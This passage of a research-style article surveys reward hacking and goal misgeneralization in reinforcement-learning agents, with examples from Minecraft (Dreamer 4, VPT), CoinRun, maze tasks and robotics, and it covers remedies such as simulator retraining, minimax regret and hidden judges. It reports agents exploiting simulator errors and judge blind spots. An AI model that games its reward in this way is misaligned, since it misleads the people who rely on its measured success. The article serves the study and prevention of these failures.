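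However, training searches for errors more persistently than a person trying to build a wall does, and Dreamer 4's model still has some. It retains only 9.6 seconds of play, and inventory items are sometimes unclear or change over time. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a video that looks coherent from one that is consistent with a single underlying world. A video in which cobblestone in the inventory gradually turns into iron could look coherent without being consistent in this sense. If the reward model accepted the iron, the agent could earn a reward by waiting.

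Several design choices make such errors harder to exploit:

- **A penalty for unusual behavior.** A penalty like VPT's for drifting away from imitation keeps the policy near situations that the recordings cover, where predictions should be most reliable.
- **Training on failures as well as successes.** Half of the clips in the second stage show players completing a task, but the world model learns only from the other half, a random sample of play. If half of all attempts at a task succeed, adding an equal number of successful attempts would make the success rate look like 75%. Hafner and colleagues wanted to avoid such optimistic predictions.
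- **Predictions that ignore the task.** The policy receives the current task, but the world model doesn't. Otherwise it might learn to generate diamonds because the agent was looking for them.
- **A fixed simulator.** During practice, only the policy and its estimates of future reward change, so training can't adjust the world model to make the task easier.
- **Noise in past frames.** The researchers slightly corrupt the frames from which the model predicts, so that small flaws in its own output are less likely to grow.

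The learning rule may also limit this exploitation. It uses only whether an action turned out better or worse than expected, not by how much, so a glitch worth a huge simulated reward counts no more than a small improvement. Hafner and colleagues chose the rule to weight tasks with different rewards equally, not to prevent exploitation.

The Dreamer 4 paper does not test what happens to exploitation when any of these features is missing. It also lacks Ha and Schmidhuber's comparison of the policy's simulated and real returns, so some exploitation could have occurred alongside the real improvement. Dreamer 4's policy still chooses actions based on the world model's internal representations, which is the kind of access that caused concern in Doom.

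### Retraining the simulator on the new policy

Like a reward model, a simulator that is accurate for one policy can be wrong for the next, because the new policy reaches situations that the simulator's training data barely covers. This is a form of distribution shift. For harder tasks, Ha and Schmidhuber proposed repeatedly running the new policy in the real environment, recording what happens, retraining the simulator on the recordings, and then training the policy again. Their Doom level was simple enough that one round sufficed.

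Robotics researchers now use such loops. *Physical AI* describes DayDreamer, which keeps updating its world model while a physical robot collects experience with the latest policy. *WoVR* (2026) updates its world model less often. It first trains the model on the original policy's attempts. After the policy has practiced in simulation, it collects a limited number of real attempts by the improved policy and refines the model on them. This requires far less supervision than practicing on the real robot throughout.

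*Rollback* (2026) explains why expert demonstrations are a poor basis for a simulator. Experts rarely make the mistakes a learning policy makes, so a simulator trained on their data may predict that a block stays upright when it should topple. The software then labels the attempt a success, and the policy learns to repeat it. To correct such errors, the researchers add the policy's real attempts, including failures, to the simulator's training data.

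Retraining is well suited to this problem because an exploit draws the agent toward the simulator's error. In the two-direction example, an agent that has learned to step right will do so in the real game, and its deaths will provide the missing data. But rare errors take time to show up. If stepping right is fatal 1% of the time, an agent has a 37% chance of surviving 100 such steps, in which case the new data would seem to confirm the mistake. Over a horizon of 100 steps, that mistake reduces the return by half.

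Each round also corrects only the errors that the current policy encounters, and the next policy may encounter others. The loop requires access to the real environment and a reliable way to tell whether each attempt succeeded. Dreamer 4 was trained without either, and Hafner and colleagues suggest adding small amounts of corrective real play in future work.

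## Correct rewards and the wrong visual cue

An agent can fail even when its reward is correct and it trains in the real game. If it has learned to head for the red lamp that hung above the exit in every training level, it will walk efficiently to the wrong place in a new level where the lamp is in a dead end.

This is goal misgeneralization, in which a policy that did well in training keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) gave the first demonstrations in agents built on neural networks in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They distinguish this failure from reward hacking by whether the behavior earns the training reward. The boat in CoastRunners scored well while it circled, and VPT's ghost crafting also earned points, but the agent that follows the lamp into a dead end earns nothing.

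| Failure | Training reward during the failure | Behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | High | Coherent |
| Goal misgeneralization | Low | Coherent |
| Incompetence | Low | Stuck, random or aimless |

To decide whether an agent's behavior is coherent, Langosco and colleagues compare the explanation that it was trying to reach some square with the explanation that it followed a rule with no goal behind it. In a test on a small grid, the method gave a 99.99% probability that a policy was pursuing a goal when it walked to where the goal used to be. The probability was 6.7% for a policy that got stuck after its starting position changed. The calculation quickly becomes unworkable in large environments, so in a game like Minecraft researchers have to judge coherence by watching the agent.

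In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) add the condition that the agent must still be capable of the intended task in the new situation. They consider it capable if a little extra training would make it do the task well. Otherwise, they count the failure as a lack of capability.

### The villager under the leaves

Jucys and colleagues looked for this failure in VPT. Image-recognition networks often rely on incidental features, so the researchers suspected that VPT might mistake a villager, one of Minecraft's human-like characters, for a tree trunk if the villager wore brown and stood under leaves. In ordinary villages, VPT sometimes attacked villagers under leaves, but they quickly ran away and the agent stopped attacking.

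The researchers then built a scene in which four invisible blocks kept the villager in place, with leaves and logs above its head. VPT approached this "villager-tree" in most episodes and punched the villager to death in roughly 30% of them. Killing a villager takes about 20 punches, and VPT's reward had never encouraged it, since the attack earned nothing and used up time.

In normal play, such attacks end when the villager runs away. The fence prevented this, so the 30% figure is weak evidence of how often VPT kills villagers that are free to run. The blocks also kept the agent from coming closer, where the villager might have looked less like a trunk. Jucys and colleagues call the scene contrived and describe their behavioral tests as anecdotes.

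The scene shows that the attraction is not accidental. When the researchers put one villager under leaves on the left and another on the right, VPT went for the left one in about half of roughly 100 episodes and for the right one in most of the others. It ran past both toward real trees in only a few episodes, and once it turned around and left. The scene can't establish which feature attracts the agent. That would take separate trials with a villager in other clothes, without leaves, or free to move a little, and the paper reports no rates for these.

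The tests also cover only one trained network, which Jucys and colleagues compare to a biology lab with one rat. They briefly tried STEVE-1, a VPT-based agent that follows written instructions. Told to "chop trees" in a village, it ran to a house and spent several minutes destroying it. Village houses contain real wood, though, so this may reflect a loose interpretation of the instruction more than confusion between houses and trees.

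### Wrong goal or recognition error?

Jucys and colleagues describe the attack both as goal misgeneralization and as VPT mistaking a villager for a tree, but these are different explanations. VPT might have the right goal, collecting wood, and misread the image, or its goal might only ever have been to hit brown columns under leaves.

Several observations are consistent with VPT mistaking the villager for a tree. In one episode it attacked the villager and then opened its inventory, as it normally does after chopping a tree, although the inventory was empty. In another it punched the villager for three to five seconds, about as long as it takes to chop a log, then looked up and turned to the real logs overhead. The researchers also visualized the activity of one of the network's image-processing layers and found no clear boundary between the villager and the tree.

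Other observations suggest that the network detected some difference between the villager and a real tree. When a real tree was also in view, its pixels influenced VPT's output slightly more than the villager-tree's did. In a preliminary test, the researchers blocked every attack to which VPT gave a probability below 99%. The agent then left the villager alone but still chopped a tree and made a wooden pickaxe, so it had apparently been less certain about the villager than about a real trunk. The rule did not solve the problem, because the agent then got stuck trying to dig through grass.

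Behavior in this one scene can't show whether VPT pursued the wrong goal or failed to recognize the villager. The goals "chop trees" and "chop brown columns under leaves" produce the same actions until a frame contains one without the other. Langosco and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization covers the case either way, since the attack is coherent and earns no reward. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, whether the case counts depends on how easily VPT could learn the correct behavior. One could test this by training it with a penalty for hitting villagers. If it soon spared the villager and kept chopping trees, the network could probably tell them apart all along, and the fault lay in what it pursued. If it needed very long training to do so, the fault lay in recognition. Jucys and colleagues did not run such a test.

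### Color and shape in 2D mazes

The controlled experiments on visual cues used 2D games, which the agents also play from pixels. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in CoinRun, a side-scrolling game, on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end, dodging enemies on the way.

Even there, the agent's learned goal was hard to name, because the network's two outputs tracked different things and neither tracked the coin. One output estimates future reward, and its estimates were highest next to the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. The other output chooses actions, and it tracked a direction. When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent kept running right and went through it in all 114 cases, leaving the place where its reward estimates were highest.

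In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then tested it in mazes with a yellow gem and a red line. The agent chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, apparently following color rather than shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents to find out why. They first noticed that the original comparison was uneven, because the software shrank each image from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64. This made lines invisible about half the time and gems only about a fifth of the time. They built a simpler maze in which both shapes stayed visible, but most agents still preferred the yellow gem to the red line.

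Then they replaced the red line with a green one, and many agents preferred the line to the gem. The explanation they propose lies in how a computer stores color. An image consists of three grids of numbers, called channels, for red, green and blue. Yellow is bright in both the red and the green channel, so an agent can find a yellow line by using either. On a black background, the objects look like this:

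| Object | In the red channel | In the green channel |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (training goal) | Line | Line |
| Yellow gem | Gem | Gem |
| Red line | Line | Nothing |
| Green line | Nothing | Line |

An agent that relies on the green channel can't see the red line, so it goes for the yellow gem and seems to favor color. A green line looks exactly like the training goal to the same agent, so it seems to favor shape when tested with a green line instead. The agents' choices partly support this explanation. Agents that preferred a green line to a red one also tended to prefer the yellow gem to the red line, and this relationship accounted for 56% of the variation between agents.

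Chance largely determines which channel an agent learns to use. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained agents in batches of 100 that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the network's starting weights and the training levels. Agents from the same batch reached their training goal equally well but made different choices in the new mazes.

Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. If about one agent in 500 behaves this way, a designer who trains and tests 20 agents has about a 4% chance of seeing it. Because preferences can vary between training runs, a retrained VPT might also treat the villager differently.

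### Why a later study found the opposite

Brown and Young (2026) found in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* that shape usually influenced agents more than color. They trained agents to reach an object such as a red cross, then offered them pairs of other objects in 276 combinations. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses of other colors to red objects of other shapes. There were exceptions, such as an agent trained on a red diamond, which mostly followed the color.

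The two sets of experiments differ in several ways that could account for this.

| | Ramanauskas and Şimşek | Brown and Young |
|---|---|---|
| Image size | 64 by 64 pixels | 128 by 128 pixels |
| Maze size | 5 by 5 squares | 8 by 8 squares |
| Training goals | Yellow or white lines | Red, blue or black crosses, diamonds, pluses and rings |
| Agents per training setup | 100 or more | One |

Yellow and white each use several color channels, which creates the ambiguity described above, whereas Brown and Young's red and blue each use only one. Their black goals were the same color as the maze walls, which made color a poor guide, and black had the weakest influence of any feature. Visibility also matters. Langosco and colleagues' original mazes had up to 25 squares on a side, so in a 64-pixel image each square was less than three pixels wide, too small to show a shape clearly. In Brown and Young's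 mazes, each square was 16 pixels wide.

Brown and Young attribute the influence of shape to the kind of image network they used, which earlier research had found to favor shape. They tested only one such network. Neither study therefore supports a general rule about color and shape, and neither shows whether VPT responded to the villager's brown clothes, its upright outline or the leaves above it.

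### Goals left over from earlier training

Brown and Young also trained agents on one goal and then on another. After the second stage, the agents still valued features of the first goal, even those that no longer earned a reward. If both goals shared a feature, the agents valued it more strongly and learned less about the second goal's new features.

Their model of this process gives each feature a value, and an object's value is the sum of its features' values. Training raises the values of the goal's features until the goal's total value reaches a target. Suppose the target is 1, all values start at 0, and all features are equally easy to learn. An agent trains on a red cross and then on a red ring.

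| Feature | After the red cross | After the red ring as well | After the red ring alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Cross | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Ring | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

When the second stage begins, the red ring already has a value of 0.5 because it is red. The agent has to learn only the remaining 0.5, which it splits equally between the color red and the ring shape. It now reliably reaches red rings, but it values a blue cross at 0.5 and a blue ring at 0.25, so when offered both it will more often pick the cross, the shape from its earlier training.

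The full model, which lets some features be learned faster than others, correctly predicted the preferred object in 87.7% of clear-cut comparisons. A version that considered only the last training stage was correct in 77.3%, and one that included both stages but ignored their order was correct in 87.1%. Including an agent's earlier goals therefore improved the predictions much more than including their order.

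VPT also trained in stages, first by imitating people and then by reinforcement learning, so its response to the villager may come from the imitation stage. This is only a possibility, because both of Brown and Young's stages used reinforcement learning.

### Following a bad guide

Shah and colleagues found a case in a 3D world where perception is less likely to be the cause of the failure. An agent has to visit colored spheres in an order it isn't told. Each correct sphere earns 1 point and each wrong one loses 1 point. During training, a guide that knew the order sometimes accompanied the agent, which learned to follow the guide and remember the route.

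The researchers then replaced the guide with one that always went to a wrong sphere next. The agent still followed it, moving skillfully around obstacles while losing points. The first sphere always earns a point, so following this guide through ten spheres scores 1 − 9 = −8, while an agent that does nothing scores 0. When the researchers instead turned the agent's observations upside down, it got stuck. This was a failure of competence, and it lowered the score much less.

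*Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022) introduced this agent, which sensed its world through rays instead of pixels. Its sensor sent out a 14-by-14 grid of rays in all directions, and each ray returned the type of the first object it hit, its distance and, for spheres, its color. Human players in the same world saw ordinary camera images. Because the agent did not, ambiguous images played no part in this case, which is evidence about 3D agents in general.

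That makes it a useful contrast to the villager. The sensor labeled spheres and other characters correctly, and the agent received its latest reward as an input, so it had the information it needed to notice that the guide was wrong. But the guide had always been right in training, so the agent had never needed to learn when to stop following it.

*Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2023) describes agents in a small, empty world that first learned to follow the guide, then to remember its route, and finally to work out the order by trying spheres themselves. Shah and colleagues tested an agent from a different training process, which made the worlds gradually harder while keeping the agent's use of the guide high. This may have kept the agent from learning to do without the guide. Shah and colleagues relay a suggestion to train with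 a wider range of guides, including unreliable ones.

### A failed retraining in Minecraft

Claims about learned goals are harder to support when an agent fails to learn. In one Minecraft project, researchers tried to retrain the agent VPT to make an iron sword. They divided the task into five phases, each with rewards for the materials needed next. VPT either kept its old behavior or started wandering at random. The researchers concluded that it probably contained an internal optimizer, a part of the network that pursues its own goals from earlier training and overrides the new reward.

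Poor exploration also explains the result. An agent can't learn from a reward it never receives, and the researchers note that VPT was unlikely to find the necessary steps by chance. Each of the five phases lasted 10,000 game steps in ten simultaneous copies of the game. Even if every copy ran for the full 10,000 steps, the total was 500,000 frames, compared with 16.8 billion in VPT's original reinforcement learning. The training also penalized the agent for departing from its earlier policy, which encouraged it to keep some of its old behavior.

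It is also unclear whether the reward was correct. The agent lost 0.1 points per step and 50 points for dying. If death ended the episode, an agent that found nothing would lose more by surviving for over 500 more steps (25 seconds) than by dying immediately.

A second experiment in the same project weakens the case for a hidden goal. The researchers rewarded VPT for reaching new areas and staying alive, and it learned to explore and to avoid monsters and falls. New areas are easy to find, so this reward arrived often. VPT's old habits evidently did not block every new goal, although exploring is also closer to what it already did. In a third experiment, an agent rewarded only for collecting items never learned to eat or build a shelter. This was a failure of competence, since living longer would have let it collect more.

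The sword experiment also falls outside the definition, because the agent never did well on the new reward. Better evidence would come from an agent that had already learned to make the sword. The researchers could give it enough iron for either a sword or a pickaxe, reward only the sword, and see whether it kept making pickaxes.

### Training where the agent loses most

When the wrong goal earns the same reward as the right one in training, designers can add levels where the rewards differ. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the failure by placing the coin at a random position in just 2% of the training levels. But designers often don't know which levels to add, and levels that appear rarely in training may have little effect.

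Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, propose choosing levels by regret, the difference between the best return possible in a level and the return the agent gets there:

regret = best possible return − agent's return.

Suppose a mouse has to find cheese in a maze. The cheese is in the corner in 99% of training levels and elsewhere in the rest. The best possible return is 1 in both kinds of level. One policy always goes to the corner, while another looks for the cheese but makes occasional mistakes.

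| Policy | Return, cheese in corner | Return, cheese elsewhere | Average in training | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the corner | 1.00 | 0 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Go to the cheese | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

Ordinary training maximizes average reward, so it favors going to the corner unless more than 2% of the levels are unusual. Minimax regret favors the policy with the smallest maximum regret, which goes to the cheese however rare the unusual levels are.

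Regret also works better here than the lowest return. If a wall seals off the cheese in one level, every policy gets 0 there, so the lowest return can't distinguish between them. Every policy's regret in that level is also 0, because no policy could have done better, so the level doesn't affect the choice.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove two results about training that gets within a small margin ε of its objective's best value. Ordinary training can produce a policy that pursues the wrong goal if at most a share ε of levels separate the two goals. A policy within ε of the smallest possible worst-case regret gets within ε of the best return on any mix of the available levels.

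In practice, a second program looks for levels where the agent's regret is high and trains the agent on them more often. The researchers tested this in three grid games, with the following results:

- **Cheese in the corner.** Ordinary training needed about 10% unusual levels to avoid the failure. Every regret-based method succeeded with 1%.
- **Cheese on a dish.** The cheese usually lies on a dish, and the agent may learn to seek the dish. Ordinary training already succeeded with about 1% unusual levels, and regret-based methods coped with fewer.
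- **Keys and chests.** The agent earns points by opening chests, but keys are scarce in most training levels, so it may learn to hoard them. Ordinary training needed about 10%, and one regret-based method did worse than that.

The last failure came from estimating regret. Designers rarely know the best possible return, so the program instead used the highest return the agent had ever achieved in that level. If the best possible return is 1 but the agent has never scored above 0.2, a current return of 0.2 gives an estimated regret of 0, when the true regret is 0.8. With exact regret, the most flexible method succeeded in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 was unusual. If there were no unusual levels, it could succeed only if it could create them by editing other levels.

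These agents received grids of yes-or-no values that marked where each object was. With pixels, the guarantee is weaker. Suppose two levels look identical, but the cheese is on the left in one and on the right in the other, and the agent gets only one try. Any policy has a regret of at least 0.5 in one of them, so minimizing the largest regret no longer rules out a policy that follows the wrong cue in other levels, as long as its regret there is at most 0.5.

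The method also requires a correct reward in the unusual levels. If a reward model has learned to reward the lamp above the exit, an agent that follows the lamp into a dead end has no regret under that model. Regret also omits any harm that the reward doesn't penalize. VPT's reward had no penalty for killing a villager, so an attack would increase regret only by delaying later rewards. With VPT's discount factor of 0.999, a five-second delay lowers the value of all later rewards by about 10%, whether the agent spends that time attacking a villager or punching a rock.

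## Finding and reducing these failures

In most of these failures, the training score looks good, so designers have to compare it with something else. For example, a hypothetical agent must shut the gate of a sheep pen. It trains in a learned simulator, where a vision-language model judges success from the final frame. Each figure below comes from 1,000 attempts.

| Where the agent played | What scored it | Before training | After training |
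|---|---|---|---|
| Learned simulator | Judge with one view | 31% | 92% |
| Real game | Judge with one view | 30% | 80% |
| Real game | Judge with two views | 29% | 55% |
| Real game | Game engine | 29% | 50% |
| Real game, lamp moved | Game engine | 28% | 10% |

To **compare the proxy with ground truth**, the designer saves copies of the policy during training, runs each in the real game, and plots the success rates measured by the judge and the engine. If both curves rise together, the reward probably works on these levels. If the judge's curve keeps rising after the engine's levels off or falls, the agent is hacking the reward. If both stay low, the agent may be incompetent or may be collecting a novelty bonus instead, so the designer plots the bonus too. Here the gap grew from 1 point to 30, so the policy has learned to exploit the judge's errors.

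The engine's check also has to match the goal. Li and colleagues cite an analysis of failed robot episodes, which found that the instruction omitted or contradicted a success condition in about a quarter of them.

**Designers should replay high-scoring episodes from another camera.** The judge accepted 300 attempts in which the gate stayed open. When it also sees a side view, it rejects 240 of them, because a post had hidden the gap. An extra camera or a depth cue would help with those. The judge still accepts the other 60, even though the side view shows the gap, so fixing those requires a better judge. Designers should also replay real successes, because the side view makes the judge reject 10 of those 500. In CoastRunners, a second camera would only have confirmed that the boat hit its targets, which would have suggested that the scoring rule was at fault.

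**Changing one visual feature at a time** can show which cue an agent follows. Every training level had a red lamp on the gatepost. When the designer moves only the lamp, success falls to 10% and the agent usually walks straight to the lamp. Moving a barrel instead has no effect, so not just any change causes the failure. This is goal misgeneralization if the judge gives no reward for reaching the lamp. If the judge does reward it, the reward is also tied to the wrong cue. Aimless wandering would indicate incompetence instead. The remedy is to train on levels where the lamp is away from the gate, which minimax regret can help select.

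Testing a policy in the real game can reveal behavior that works only in the learned simulator. With the same judge and starting scenes, the trained policy scores 92% in the simulator and 80% in the real game. The gap was only 1 point before training, so the policy has probably learned such behavior. A constant gap would suggest that the simulator was just easier. Retraining the simulator on the policy's attempts in the real game addresses the growing gap.

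A designer who ran only the first test might fix the judge and still have an agent that fails wherever the lamp is not on the gate.

### Sorting failures before training

These tests find a fault after the agent has learned to exploit it. *CriticHack* describes a check that needs only attempts by the initial policy. The designer groups the attempts by outcome and compares each outcome's average reward with the average reward of the attempts that outcome could replace. If the outcome's average is higher, training should make that outcome more common.

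The usual accuracy check did not reveal the problem with the robot that opened the wrong drawer. The reward model had an 85% chance of scoring a random success above a random failure, but only a 54% chance of scoring it above a wrong-drawer attempt. The overall figure was high because most failures achieved little and scored low.

The researchers also tested the rule on a stacking task. The initial policy chose a cube by its position, so stacking the wrong cube mainly replaced stacking the right one. Before training, they predicted which of three arrangements would make this failure more common. Wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% in the predicted arrangement and disappeared in the other two.

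Their repair redraws each recorded attempt with every object that the instruction doesn't name back in its original place, then scores the new images. A robot that opened the wrong drawer now appears to have done nothing. Training on this reward raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.9 points. The original reward raised them by 10.2 and 10.9 points. A game engine could redraw saved scenes in the same way, but this would not help with the sheep pen, where the misleading object is the gate. The check also can't reveal an exploit that the initial policy never produces.

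### Do stronger agents fail more often?

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* tested nine flawed rewards in four environments: highway traffic, a pandemic, insulin dosing and the 2D Atari game Riverraid. The researchers varied the number of weights in the agents' networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000. In the five cases where agents hacked the reward, larger networks tended to earn more proxy reward and less true reward, and in four of the five the agent's behavior changed abruptly at a certain size.

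In one traffic task, the researchers wanted short commutes but rewarded high average speed. Agents with small networks merged onto the highway and slowed the other cars slightly. Agents with networks above a certain size stopped on the ramp, so the many cars already on the highway moved faster, but the cars on the ramp never arrived. This failure was hard to predict from the smaller networks' results.

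Only the Riverraid agents worked from pixels, and their results were mixed. One version rewarded agents for surviving while shooting as little as possible, while the true measure was the game's score. Agents with larger networks flew better and so scored more points, but some agents exploited a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level. In another version, where the reward gave too little weight to smooth flying, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it.

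Better information didn't prevent hacking either. When more testing in the pandemic task gave the agent more accurate infection data, its proxy reward barely changed and its true reward fell slightly.

In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) hypothesize that the problem grows with capability. They expect models to move from exploiting superficial features to manipulating the judge and its instruments, and their examples include tricks with camera angles. Their survey deals mainly with language and multimodal models. The NetHack agent that used hallucination to complete the Oracle task is consistent with their hypothesis, since earlier agents had missed that loophole.

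Greater skill can also make the intended strategy more rewarding. In the earlier example of the simulated hand, blocking the view earned 0.855 per attempt and grasping earned 0.9 times its success rate. A hand that grasped successfully in more than 95% of attempts would therefore earn more by grasping, unless it also became better at blocking the view. In CoastRunners, better racing would not have helped, because circling earned more than even a well-driven race. Whether greater skill helps depends on the reward and on which skill improves faster. Neither the 2022 experiments nor the survey shows how often it helps in 3D games played from the screen.

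### Staying close to a trusted policy

One remedy limits how far training can move from a policy that the designer already trusts, such as one that imitates human players. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, work out how much protection this gives. Let π₀ be the trusted policy and r the correlation between the proxy and the true reward across the situations and actions that π₀ encounters. P(π) and T(π) are now policy π's average proxy and true rewards per step, and σ_P and σ_T are the standard deviations of the two rewards under π₀. Then

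(T(π) − T(π₀)) / σ_T ≥ (1/r) · [(P(π) − P(π₀)) / σ_P − √((1 − r²)·χ²)].

The term χ² (chi-squared) measures how differently the two policies spend their time:

χ² = Σ F(s, a)² / F₀(s, a) − 1.

Here F and F₀ are the two policies' discounted visit counts, scaled so that each set adds up to 1.

The inequality holds because the proxy has a part that follows the true reward and a part that is unrelated to it. The distance between the policies limits how much the unrelated part can contribute, so any gain in the proxy beyond that limit must reflect real improvement. For example, if r = 0.8, the proxy gain is 1.5 standard deviations and χ² is 4, the true reward must have risen by at least (1.5 − 0.6 × 2) / 0.8 = 0.375 standard deviations. If χ² is 9 instead, the bound is −0.375, so the true reward may have fallen.

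Training can therefore maximize

P(π) − λ·√χ², with λ = σ_P·√(1 − r²).

This penalty differs in two ways from the usual one, which uses KL divergence to compare the policies' action probabilities. It compares how the policies spend their time, and it uses χ², which grows much faster than KL divergence when the new policy does something the trusted one rarely did. If the trusted policy spends 1% of its time facing a wall and the new one spends 50%, √χ² is 4.9 and the KL divergence is 1.6. If the trusted policy spends only 0.1% of its time there, √χ² rises to 15.8 and the KL divergence to 2.8.

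The new penalty also compares where the policies spend their time, which can change greatly after a small change in actions. Suppose an agent that enters a certain corner never leaves it during a 1,000-step episode. Raising its chance of entering from 0.01% to 1% per step barely changes its action probabilities but raises the share of time it spends in the corner from about 5% to 90%. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities can guarantee an improvement in true reward. VPT used a penalty on action probabilities, and it did not prevent ghost crafting.

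They tested the method on the traffic, pandemic and insulin tasks, on a language model, and in a 2D grid world where a robot waters tomatoes. When the robot stands under a sprinkler, every tomato looks watered to it, so this task resembles a 3D game in which the frame misleads the agent. The table gives median true rewards over five runs (higher is better), with traffic and insulin in thousands.

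| Task | Trusted policy | Proxy with no penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on visits | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The penalty on visits prevented a collapse in every task, but the researchers used the true reward to pick its best strength. A designer who doesn't have the true reward can't do this and doesn't know r either. In the traffic task, a penalty one-quarter as strong as the best one gave a median true reward of −54.35, nearly as bad as no penalty.

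The method can work poorly when the trusted policy is weak. It closed about 85% of the gap between the trusted policy and a policy trained on the true reward in the traffic and insulin tasks, but only 11% in the pandemic task. The trusted policy in the pandemic task imitated a mix of hand-written and real government strategies, which scored far below what was possible, and the penalty discouraged the agent from moving far from them. In Minecraft, if the trusted policy has never made a diamond pickaxe, F₀ is zero for that step and χ² is infinite for any policy that makes one, so the penalty would rule out reaching the goal.

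Pixels also make χ² harder to estimate. In practice, a second network estimates it by learning to distinguish situations the agent reaches from those the trusted policy reaches. If this network receives only frames, it can't tell a finished house from a wall that looks identical. An agent that stared at the wall as often as the trusted policy looked at houses would receive no penalty. Giving the network the game engine's state would solve the problem, and this is possible because only the policy has to work from pixels.

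*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) presents a method that trains against the worst proxy with a given correlation instead of one fixed proxy. The method achieved better worst-case returns than Laidlaw and colleagues' algorithm.

Measuring a policy's distance from a trusted policy is a less reliable way to detect these failures. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* tested three detectors that compared a suspect policy's action probabilities with a trusted policy's. Each detector performed near or below chance on at least one of five tasks.

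### A judge outside the training loop

A designer can also train an agent with an imperfect judge and use a separate judge to decide whether to keep the result. *Keep or Roll Back?* (Huang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested this on simulated robot arms and driving, using a four-step process for each update.

1. The researchers fixed a set of test situations and a judge, and hid both from the training program.
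2. The training program produced a new policy using its own judge.
3. The old and new policies attempted the same hidden situations. After each pair of attempts, software updated a range of plausible values for the average difference in their scores.
4. The researchers kept the new policy if the whole range rose above zero. If the range fell below zero, or still included zero when the testing budget ran out, they restored the old policy.

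The range accounts for repeated checking, so the chance of keeping a policy that is no better than the old one is at most 5% per update, however long testing continues. Over 20 updates, that means at most one such mistake on average. The guarantee holds only if the hidden situations stay hidden, because a policy fitted to them would pass the test without being better elsewhere.

In driving, the training program's own judge kept 3 of 30 updates, and all three made the policy worse in a city it had not trained on. The hidden judge rolled back all 15 of the updates it evaluated. It could still approve better policies. The researchers gave it 76 pairs of driving policies whose true difference they knew, and it approved 11 of the 12 pairs in which the second policy was better and none of the 59 in which the second policy was worse. In a separate setup where training did produce gains, the policy's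 score rose from 0.638 to 0.674 under the hidden judge and to 0.649 under the training program's judge.

The benefit was smaller for the robot arm. In 45 updates, its training judge kept one worse policy and rolled back three real gains. After one update, it accepted 65 of 196 failures as successes, including some where the gripper still held the object at the edge of the basket. Yet the final policies improved by an average of 21 points when this judge chose which updates to keep, compared with 18 when the hidden judge did. On new starting positions, they gained 2 points with the training judge and 6 with the hidden one.

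Huang and colleagues trace false gains to two sources: the judge may score the attempts it sees incorrectly, or a real gain may not carry over to new situations. A more accurate judge fixes only the first problem. In one set of driving runs, even perfectly accurate scores on the training program's own test scenes would have led the program to keep 8 of 15 updates, and all 8 made performance worse in the new city. For a game, the hidden tests should therefore use worlds reserved for testing, including some where the lamp is not on the gate.

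A stronger general-purpose judge didn't replace the hidden judge either. Three of five ready-made judges accepted more of the 196 failures than the training judge had. The largest, Qwen3-VL-32B, accepted only 3% of the failures but rejected 31% of real successes across all the recorded attempts.

The hidden judges in these simulations used exact scores from the simulator. A vision-language model used as the hidden judge could make the same mistakes as the training judge. If a post blocked both judges' view of the open gate, the test could confirm a false gain, because its guarantee covers only the hidden judge's scores.

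### Looking inside the network

Researchers can also examine how a policy processes an image. *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton and colleagues, 2020) analyzed an agent that played CoinRun. To check the analysis, the researchers edited the network to blind the agent to particular hazards, then recorded which hazards made the edited agents fail. This test gives stronger evidence than a picture of what the network appears to respond to, because it checks a prediction about behavior.

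They also proposed that networks trained in more varied environments are easier to interpret. If so, the method may work worst on the agents designers most need to check, such as one whose training levels all had a lamp beside the exit.

Jucys and colleagues found a part of VPT's network whose activity changed when the Minecraft agent looked up to chop the logs above it. But disabling single parts like this one changed the agent's actions only when it was already uncertain. If VPT attacks a tree with more than 99.99% probability, disabling a part that helps it recognize trees might not visibly change its behavior.

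Single episodes were also misleading. When VPT was given an iron pickaxe and placed before a tree and a block of diamond ore, it chose the tree the first time and the ore the second time. In another test, it threw away the logs it had been given and went to chop more, and the researchers needed over 500 episodes to see this again. A behavior that occurs on average once in 500 episodes has a 37% chance of not appearing in the next 500, and about 1,500 episodes are needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

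*Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Pandev, 2025) mapped which parts of the image influenced five agents, some of them trained with novelty rewards, and measured how widely their attention spread. Such a map might show that an agent is fixated on a television, but not whether it is seeking novelty or has mistaken the screen for its goal.

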